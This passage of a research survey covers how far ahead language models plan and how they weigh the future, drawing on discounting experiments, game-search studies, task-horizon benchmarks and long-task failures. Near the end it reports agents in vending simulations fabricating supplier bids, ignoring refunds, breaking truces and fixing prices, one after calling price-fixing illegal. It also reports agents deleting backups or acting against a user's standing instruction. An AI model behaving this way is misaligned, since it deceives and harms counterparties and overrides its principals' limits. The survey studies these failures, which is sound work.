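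A more direct test would be to train copies of one capable model on the same long tasks, with the reward reaching back one round, ten rounds or the whole task, and then measure damage during the task and after it ends. If the reasoning about horizons and side effects is right, a shorter reach should reduce harmful schemes that take several rounds to increase the reward, but make little difference to damage that the reward doesn't account for. In a 2025 interview, Lindner said his team had hoped to run realistic experiments, but the agents available when they started were too weak for the training to work. He expected such experiments to be much easier by then.

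## What language models say they prefer between now and later

The discount factor used in training doesn't determine how a finished language model weighs the future, so several research groups have borrowed a method from economics and psychology. They repeatedly ask a model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and estimate its discount rate from the answers.

### From choices to a curve

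Suppose a model chooses $100 today over $150 or $180 in a year, but chooses $220 in a year over $100 today. Its indifference point, the later amount that is as attractive as $100 today, is then around $200, so a dollar in a year is worth about 50 cents to it today. Researchers repeat this for other delays and fit a curve through the resulting points.

The pump controller's constant γ gives an exponential curve, but people's answers usually fit a hyperbolic curve better:

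V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the later sum, D is the delay, V is what the sum is worth now, and a higher k means more impatience. The size of k depends on the unit of D. With D in days, k = 0.013 makes a dollar in a year worth 1/(1 + 0.013 × 365), or about 17 cents, while k = 0.005 makes it worth about 35 cents. To give up $100 today, someone would need about $575 in a year at the first rate, or about $283 at the second.

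Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds as time passes. At k = 0.013, they prefer $60 today to $100 in 60 days, which is worth only $56 to them now. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $10 and $15, so the same person plans to wait for the $100, but a year later will take the $60. An exponential discounter never reverses, because only the 60-day gap between the payments matters.

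### A hyperbolic curve doesn't imply patience

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether language models' preferences are consistent enough to count as values. In one experiment, they asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount at which a model would be equally likely to take the money now or wait.

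A hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve fitted poorly. As models increased in scale, hyperbolic curves fitted their answers better and exponential curves fitted worse. This trend covers only models with fairly orderly answers, because the researchers left the others out of the main analysis.

Mazeika and colleagues infer from the shape of the curve that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". This is true only in comparison with an exponential curve that matches at short delays. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.013 values a dollar in one year at 17 cents and a dollar in ten years at 2 cents. An exponential discounter who agrees about the first dollar values the second at a few millionths of a cent. But an exponential discounter who takes off only 3% a year values the second dollar at 74 cents, and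 gives more weight than the hyperbolic discounter to any payment due in the next 230 years or so.

A hyperbolic curve can fit well at any level of patience, because patience depends on the discount parameter k. The experiment also covered only five years, so applying the curve to later decades is extrapolation. Larger models may simply be better at reproducing how people answer such questions.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that models value things for what they lead to. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. Judging by their preferences among these situations and outcomes, larger models came closer to valuing each starting situation for its likely outcome. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. This suggests that the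 models have some foresight and give some weight to outcomes, though only one step ahead.

### Telling a model to be patient

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions can change a model's patience. The researchers gave 12 models a series of eight questions, each offering a choice between sums of about 20 cents, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would switch to the later payment. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

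The researchers then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. A model that followed both instructions perfectly would move its discount factor by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close. GPT-4o tended to discount the future more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The two reasoning models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. They favoured the future when told to act as an AI. Telling models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference.

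Following these instructions shows that a model can identify what a patient person would choose, but it doesn't show how patient the model's choices are without the instructions. Many of the other models showed little sign of any preference. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while the smaller Llama model and GPT-4o gave such scattered answers that Mazyaki and colleagues compare these two models to random number generators.

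GPT-4o produced a smooth curve in one study and scattered answers in the other, and the difference in format may be why. Mazeika and colleagues combined many separate choices, while Mazyaki and colleagues required the model to compare eight pairs of payments and report the result as a single digit. A model that can't work through the comparisons before replying might fail at this task whatever its preferences. But separate choices can also produce disorderly answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 later. Most models, including several reasoning models, didn't respond to the delay and the extra money as ordinary discounting would predict.

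### Patient on one test and impatient on another

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a 27-question survey that psychologists developed to compare heroin users with other people. One question offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. Someone with a discount rate of k = (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day, would be indifferent between the two, so anyone who waits has a lower k. The researchers gave each model the k that agreed with the most of its answers.

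| | k per day | Value today of $1 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 63 cents |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 52 cents |
| Qwen3-4B, told that it is a heroin user | 0.0041 | 40 cents |
| People who don't use drugs | 0.013 | 17 cents |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that language models discount the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. The 3 comes from a model playing a heroin user, and without that role the range is about 5 to 8. Even the ordinary prompt for the Qwen models, small open models from Alibaba, told them to be a 35-year-old with a stable job. The survey therefore measured how the models play a person as much as what they prefer themselves.

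A second test of the same Qwen models gave the opposite result. For each question, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find exactly where the model switched between the two sums. Where they found a switching point, the median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, both higher than the human figure of 0.013. They found no switching point for 19 of Qwen3-8B's 27 questions.

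Reasoning before answering didn't make the choices more sensible. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week because immediate money "can be used for immediate needs or opportunities". In the role of a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. In both cases, it had given almost the same argument for taking the money immediately.

The first method can hide such answers, because it picks the k that agrees with most of the 27 choices, and a few erratic choices hardly affect the result. The survey is also well known, so the models may have learned typical or recommended answers to its questions.

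Earlier studies also found that models were impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) estimated high discount rates for GPT. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested sums of up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than people do. Newer models may really be more patient, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues found both patience and impatience in the same two models, so changing the method can be enough to reverse the finding.

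### Choosing with a deadline

In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most of the 960 prompts also gave a time horizon and told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within that time. If the horizon was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

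Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the ten-year payment in 47% to 53% of these cases because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer at least 94% of the time. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases.

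Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models succeeded by using a crude rule of choosing the early payment whenever the horizon was under ten years. But the correct answer in this test also changes at exactly ten years, so the pattern doesn't distinguish a crude rule from sound reasoning. Moving the later payment to year seven could tell the two apart, because a model that worked out what would arrive in time would then switch at seven. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence of shallow reasoning, since their choices at horizons of 20 and 50 years began to depend on the order of the options.

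This test mainly measures whether a model can tell which results fall within a stated period. The prompts that state no period reveal more about how much weight it gives to later results. On those prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 62% of the time, but this average is misleading because its choice depended on the order of the options. It chose the ten-year payment every time that option came second and 23% of the time when it came first.

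Waiting for the $100,000 earns a return of about 18% a year, so it doesn't require unusual patience. But the choice conflicts with the survey results. At Qwen3-4B's k of 0.0025, the $20,000 is worth about $13,700 today and the $100,000 only about $9,900, so the model should have taken the earlier payment. It chose the $100,000 in 97% of cases. People tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and ten years is far longer than the delays in the survey, so a person's answers might not match perfectly either. Still, a k estimated from small sums and short delays did not predict the model's answers to another set of hypothetical questions about money.

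### The preference inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text through 36 successive layers. One of their methods was activation patching, in which they copied the model's internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

Two prompts were identical except that one included a sentence setting an eight-month horizon. The model chose $20,000 in six months with that sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. Copying activity from the run with the sentence into the run without it had little effect at layer 20 but fully restored the choice of $20,000 at layer 24. Evidence from several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially the part of layer 24 that moves information between places in the text. The model appears to represent horizons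 in order, from seconds to centuries, then turn this into a choice between short and long just as its reply begins.

Layers 17 to 35 make up about half the network, so this is not a very precise location. The same layers carry information about whether an earlier chain of arithmetic contains mistakes, which suggests they do more than handle time.

The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs. They built the pattern from the average difference between its activity on long-term choices and on immediate ones. At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4, on a measure that averages over the words of each answer.

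Steering also changed the answers to 13 open-ended questions. When asked for advice on a major organisational challenge, the model wrote more about resilience and shared purpose when steered toward the long term, and more about immediate communication and deadlines when steered toward the short term. Another language model scored the answers from −10 for short-term thinking to +10 for long-term thinking. The largest average shifts were +2.7 and −5.7, though the researchers hadn't checked these scores against human ratings. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

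The steering results show that this internal activity affects what the model writes about time, but not that steering would make an agent avoid delayed damage during a task.

### Do the answers predict conduct?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. The discounting studies rely on stated preferences, since none of the models received any money or had to wait for it.

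Hypothetical money is also an awkward measure of concern for the future. Someone who can borrow at 5% interest should choose $110 in a year over $100 today even if they care little about next year, because they can borrow against the later payment and spend more than $100 now. A model that makes the same choice may only be giving sound financial advice. The questions are also about the chooser's own money, so they provide little evidence of how a model would weigh a future loss to someone else, such as the village with the dry well.

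Other research gives reasons to doubt that models act on the preferences they state. *Utility Engineering* includes a modest test in which models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest a little over 60% of the time. This shows some consistency between two kinds of answer, but the choices were hypothetical.

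A model whose stated preferences are consistent may still not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated seven models' preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies from their choices between pairs of options. The estimates predicted 94% of choices in pairs left out of the estimation, but the paper's subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes 20 models carry out the tasks they choose, so that each choice has a consequence. It cites work by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions.

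Forcing a model to choose can also create the appearance of a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let models remain neutral or decline to answer when stating their values. This filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the models' forced choices in concrete situations much better. But when models could also decline to choose in those situations, they were neutral so often that the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to about zero or below. Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of picking the second investment may similarly come from having to choose without a preference.

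The closest comparison involving money comes from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used them to predict the results of the final round of several games. The mismatch between predicted and actual results was most consistent for the money a model won for itself, which is also the subject of the questions in the discounting studies. Using only the final round removed any effect of planning or discounting, because no later decisions remained. The study therefore doesn't test time preference, but the mismatch appeared even without delay.

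Two other papers from 2026 come closer to testing whether models act patiently. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adapt the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or a larger reward after waiting alone with it. At each step, an agent either takes a small reward or keeps waiting for a larger one. This can show whether a model that chooses to wait keeps waiting over many turns, which a single question can't show. But a language model probably isn't tempted during a simulated wait the way a hungry child is during a real one.

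A more direct test would estimate k from a model's answers and then give the same model a job in which saving effort now creates more work later. In the irrigation pump example, an extra hour of pumping gains 1 unit today and loses 20 units in 50 days. A hyperbolic discounter leaves the pump off if 20/(1 + 50k) is greater than 1, which means k is below 0.38 per day. The survey rates and the higher medians from the switching-point test are all far below that, so a model that acted on its stated rate would leave the pump off.

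If models acted on those discount rates, an agent that foresaw the loss and gave it weight would protect the aquifer. An agent that kept pumping would more likely have failed to work out the consequences, or given the loss no weight, than have discounted it steeply. But a model that discounted as steeply as Qwen3-4B did when it turned down $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7, would run the pump.

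## Tests of how far ahead language models look

Even a model that cares a lot about the distant future could pump an aquifer dry if it didn't consider the aquifer when deciding how much water to use. Tests of lookahead set values aside by giving a model a clear goal, such as winning a game, and measuring whether it works out the later results of its actions before it acts.

### Reading a search tree from written reasoning

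Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to measure how far ahead models look in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Models have probably read far less about this game than about chess or Go, so they are less likely to have memorized good moves.

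The researchers ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the researchers analyzed only the 14 models with complete reasoning traces, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

GPT-5 read each of the 9,696 traces and turned it into a search tree. If a model wrote that it could play on one square and its opponent might reply on either of two others, the tree would show one move with two replies below it. On 140 traces that a person also transcribed, GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree 75% of the time, and most of its mistakes were small.

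The models didn't look far ahead. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, with a mean of 1.8, so a typical model considered its own move and usually one reply. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game, with experts searching deepest. The comparison is rough because that research inferred people's depth from the moves they played, while a trace shows only what a model wrote down.

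Models that searched more also won more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The benefit seems to have come from considering more candidate moves instead of following each one further. Once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate moves, depth no longer predicted a model's win rate. But there were only 14 entrants, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so a modest benefit from depth would have been hard to detect.

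### Deeper moves that don't affect the choice

A model can write out a future move without using it to choose its current one. Suppose move A creates a board worth 5 points to the model, but the opponent's best reply would cut that to −3. Move B creates a board worth 2, which would fall to 1 after the best reply. A player who takes the replies into account picks B, while one who considers only the board right after its own move picks A.

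Chen and colleagues tested which of these rules better predicted the models' moves. They scored each board with a formula that counts features such as two or three pieces in a row, and fitted the formula's weights to each model's play. The shallow rule, which ignored everything after the model's own move, predicted better for all 13 models with enough data. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the shallow rule 1,236 times and the deeper rule 512 times. Earlier research found that the deeper rule better predicted people's moves.

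Another version of the formula weighted deeper boards by an adjustable fraction, which the researchers also call γ. This γ measures how much the deeper part of the tree affects the choice, and its best-fitting value was close to zero for every model. It is not a discount on later rewards, since a win presumably mattered just as much to the player whenever it came.

The researchers then edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting the final paragraphs, where the model announces its decision, changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. With those paragraphs gone, they varied how much of the discussion of the chosen move remained:

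| What remained about the chosen move | How often each model changed its move |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Paragraphs on the move and its immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Those paragraphs and the deeper analysis | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move hardly ever changed which move the models chose. So the written reasoning did influence the models, but the deeper analysis had almost no further effect once the shallow paragraphs were there.

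When all discussion of the chosen move was removed from the trace, the models still made the same move in roughly 40% to 68% of cases. Their opening description of the board, which stayed in the trace, was often enough for them to choose that move again.

The editing may not remove all the influence of deeper analysis, which could have shaped the shallow paragraphs. A model might work through three replies, decide that a move is strong, and then write a paragraph that mentions only that move. The edit would leave that paragraph in place, even though its conclusion came from the deeper search. The comparison of rules counts against this explanation, since a model that chose this way should have fitted the deeper rule better, but that comparison depends on how well the scoring formula matches the criteria models use.

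Ignoring the deeper moves might also be sensible, because a model that often loses track of the board three moves ahead may play better if it doesn't rely on its predictions at that depth. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one possibility and cite Jiang and colleagues' finding that planners with inaccurate models of their environment do better with shorter horizons. If so, language models should make more use of deep search as they get better at tracking the board. The traces came from models released by the end of 2025, so newer ones may already do this.

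### Myopic traps

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a database of linked people, places and things. To find out where a film's director went to school, for example, an agent could follow a link from the film to the director and then another to the school. Every graph contained a path to the answer, so no failure was due to missing information.

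The researchers looked for myopic traps at the first step, which are links that score highly for immediate relevance but lead somewhere much worse than another available link. In the film example, a link to the university where the crew shot a scene might look relevant to a question about schooling but lead nowhere useful.

They compared four ways of choosing links. Averages over three sets of questions were:

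| Method | How it chooses | Fell into a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Takes the link with the best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | Keeps the eight partial paths with the best scores so far | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | Simulates two steps before choosing | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | Searches a tree of possible paths, three steps deep | 17.8% | 29.7% |

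FLARE, the researchers' own method, scores whole simulated paths, uses those scores to revise its estimates of the early links, and then takes one step before searching again.

In another test, the researchers chose the first link for the agent. All the strategies they compared did about equally well when that link was good and failed when it was a trap, so most of the difference between the strategies came from the choice of first link.

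By default, these diagnostic tests used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The high trap rate for single-step agents follows partly from the definitions, since a trap must have a high immediate score and a single-step agent always picks the option with the highest immediate score. The more informative result is that simulating two steps cut the rate by more than half.

Explicit search also helped larger models. Averaged over four models and two agent frameworks, FLARE's accuracy was 11 to 12 percentage points higher than the single-step method's on each set of questions. In one framework, the small LLaMA model with FLARE scored 73.9% on the hardest set, while GPT-4o without it scored 68.6%. In the other framework, the two scored nearly the same.

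### Three propositions and a small tree

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions about choosing by immediate scores. A tree with two branches is enough to explain them:

| Branch | Immediate score | Reward at the first step | Reward at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

An agent that follows the immediate score goes left and earns nothing. The first proposition is that there is no limit to how much such an agent can lose, since it would still go left if the 100 were a million.

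The second is that keeping more paths open doesn't remove the problem. An agent that keeps eight paths will still drop the right-hand branch before reaching its reward if nine other branches start with higher scores.

According to the third proposition, even a little lookahead can be enough. An agent that simulates what happens after the first step finds the 100 and goes right. (The paper calls this one-step lookahead, although the proof adds up the rewards from two steps.)

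An agent that counts only the next k rewards can repeatedly miss rewards that arrive just afterward. In the worst case, over a task of H steps, it loses at least (H − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down to a whole number, times the largest possible reward. For a task of 100 steps, that is at least 33 times the largest reward if the agent looks two steps ahead and 9 times if it looks nine steps ahead.

All these results depend on the assumption that the immediate score can be unrelated to what happens later. But a chess program's value function reflects later moves, and an accurate one would give the right-hand branch a score near 100. A single-step agent would then choose correctly without simulating anything.

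Wang and colleagues treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as choosing by a short-sighted score. Their experiments don't establish this, because the researchers made the single-step agents choose that way. A model that could reason freely before picking a link might consider where the link leads. The paper's propositions explain why short-sighted scores are dangerous, but the four-in-a-row study is better evidence that language models choose short-sightedly.

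### Lookahead inside the network

Models can also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". So the model had picked a likely ending several words in advance and built the line to reach it.

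An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), found similar look-ahead in the network behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero. On difficult puzzles, the researchers predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, even though the network wasn't running a search. The network was trained only on chess, so the result shows that such networks can learn to look ahead, but not that language models do.

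These findings make the four-in-a-row results harder to interpret, because a seemingly shallow judgement of a move may already include some lookahead inside the network. Even the simple features in the researchers' scoring formula reflect a little lookahead, since three pieces in a row matter only because a fourth could win. The safest conclusion is that models make little use of the deeper moves they write out.

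The models in these studies look ahead internally by a line of verse or a few chess moves. Planning a rhyme is easier than predicting a side effect, because the model writes every word between the plan and its result. To foresee that a well will run dry, it would have to predict how an aquifer responds to pumping.

### Tasks that take a day

Set against these results, METR's task horizons (in human working time, at a 50% success rate) are strikingly long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate figures:

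| Model | Released | Task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

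The 12-hour figure is already very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to establish an upper limit.

Requiring more reliable success shortens the horizon a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% standard is little help in judging reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems.

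If Claude Opus 4.5 ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, a 50% success rate at 289 minutes would imply an 80% success rate at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate is 27 minutes. One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Another is that the agent repairs many of its mistakes, so a longer task doesn't add risk at a constant rate. METR had few long tasks, so exactly how the success rate falls with task length is uncertain.

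METR's more recent work on Anthropic measured the company's rate of progress and didn't produce a new task horizon. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement.

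Progress on ordinary work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the extrapolations would predict.

### How shallow search can be enough

A model can finish a day's work without planning the day in advance if it finds out quickly when something has gone wrong. Suppose each attempt an agent makes to fix a bug has an independent 30% chance of working, and a test shows within seconds whether it did. The chance that at least one attempt works is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten, even if the agent never predicts the result of any of them. But if a failed first attempt deletes the only copy of the data, the agent can't try again, and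 its chance of success stays at 30%.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges. Software can score every task automatically, very few tasks penalize mistakes, and few require an agent to use a limited resource carefully. By contrast, taking too much water from an aquifer, which is a limited resource, is a mistake that may take years to undo.

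The software around a model, known as a harness, also helps. It runs the model's commands, returns error messages, stores notes and restarts failed steps. *The Horizon Gap*, the survey by Chen and colleagues, notes that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. Marcus likewise thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from harnesses, code interpreters and verification tools.

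Training can also replace explicit search with habits. An agent that has learned to run the tests before submitting its code avoids many later problems, even if it doesn't think about them each time. Wang and colleagues tested several agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which some early mistakes can't be undone. A standard agent completed 61.3% of the tasks, and 77.8% with FLARE added. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without a search tree. The comparison is loose because training changes more than how an agent chooses its actions, but it suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of searching ahead.

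The number of steps in a plan is also a poor guide to how much time it covers. A plan to write a program and then test it on last year's data has only two steps but may take two days to carry out. Each step can contain hundreds of smaller decisions that the agent makes as it reaches them.

Repeated attempts help less when good ideas are rare or expensive to test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, and that a person is better value than any of these models above a budget of $3,300. The test doesn't isolate lookahead,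 but its results fit a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents do well on small, cheap tasks and fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow.

Feedback, retries and habits offer little protection against delayed side effects. If the water table falls after an agent has finished its task, the agent gets no error message in time to try something else. A habit from training will help only if training penalised similar damage. So an agent might care about a village's water supply and still drain it by completing a week's work on an irrigation system.

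### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested agents on longer versions of tasks they could already do. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

In the robot tasks, the model had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it couldn't respond if a block ended up in the wrong place. Success rates fell steeply as the tasks got longer:

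| | Shortest tasks | Longer | Longer still | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

If a long task were four independent tasks, each with a 93% chance of success, an agent would complete all four about 74% of the time. The actual rates were much lower, which suggests that combining tasks creates new difficulties, such as one block getting in the way of another. However, every rate is a multiple of 1/27, so each probably comes from only about 27 attempts.

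In the other domains, agents could see the results of their actions as they went, but their success rates still dropped sharply once the tasks became long enough. On websites, this happened when tasks were made only slightly longer, while for operating systems and databases the drop came later. Some of the early decline on websites and operating systems may be an artefact of task selection, because the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, and some of those successes may have been lucky.

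A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. About 72.5% came from misunderstood instructions, undetected changes in the environment, bad plans or early errors that grew. The rest came from limited memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their main breakdown groups failures by domain, not task length, so it is weak evidence for that shift. The categories also overlap, since an agent can make a bad plan because it forgot a constraint. On a sample of 40 failures, two experts agreed only moderately, although the language model's labels closely matched those of one human annotator.

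Some of the examples show agents failing to look even one step ahead. In one, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it finishes copying the data. When the move fails, there is no backup to restore from. Checking what would happen if the next step failed would have revealed the danger.

In another example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payment records. Much later, while cleaning up the database, the agent proposes deleting an index on the payment tables, even though the instruction is still in its context. Looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent has to check its plan against an instruction it already has. An irrigation agent that stopped applying a pumping limit halfway through the summer could do as much damage as one that never foresaw the well running dry.

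## What long-running agents do about delayed and unrequested effects

When an agent does damage during a long job, it may not have foreseen the damage, may have foreseen it but given it no weight, or may have accepted it for the sake of the task. The last two can leave identical logs, but the agent's behavior will differ when the damage is easy to avoid. For example, a pump controller that gives no weight to a village's water supply will drain the village well to save a second's work. If the controller drained the well only to save the harvest, it will stop once the harvest is in.

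Nobody deliberately varies how hard it is for an agent to hold back in a real incident, so the best evidence comes from cases where the agent happened to have an easy way to do so.

### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it only on its final bank balance. The agent manages stock, prices and daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers who may be adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that each agent starts with $500 and that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

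In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first, with an average of $11,182 over five runs. Earning that much takes some foresight, since stock bought today earns nothing until it arrives and sells. There is still a lot of room for improvement, because a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids, broke truces with competitors and ignored refunds. An agent could ignore refunds because it is short-sighted or because it plans carefully. Suppose a refund costs $3 and keeps a customer who brings in 10 cents of profit a day. The refund pays for itself in 30 days, so an agent that wants the highest balance on day 365 should pay refunds until about day 335 and then stop. But if the simulated customers come back whether or not they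 get their money, refusing gives a higher final balance on every day of the year. The timing of the refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

The prompt encourages this conduct with an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the agent's balance after a year, so an agent that ignores refunds may simply be following instructions.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. GPT-5.6 Sol won the July 24 round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

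Agents that plan further ahead make such agreements more stable, which hurts customers. Suppose each machine earns $30 a day while everyone keeps to the agreed price. A machine that undercuts the others earns $45 that day, but they then cut their own prices and everyone earns $20 a day from then on. Undercutting increases a machine's total earnings for the year only if it happens on one of the last two days. An agent that plans to day 365 will therefore keep to the agreed price until then, while one that plans for only a day or two, including today, will undercut immediately.

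Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, left clearer evidence of what it understood. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. (With so few runs, two equally inclined models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.)

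Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) interprets this as rationalisation, where models do what their training rewarded but avoid thinking of themselves as bad. Whatever the motive, the model knew the usual objection to price-fixing before it acted. It also knew it was in a simulation, so it might care about real customers but not simulated ones.

### Coding agents and their earlier shortcuts

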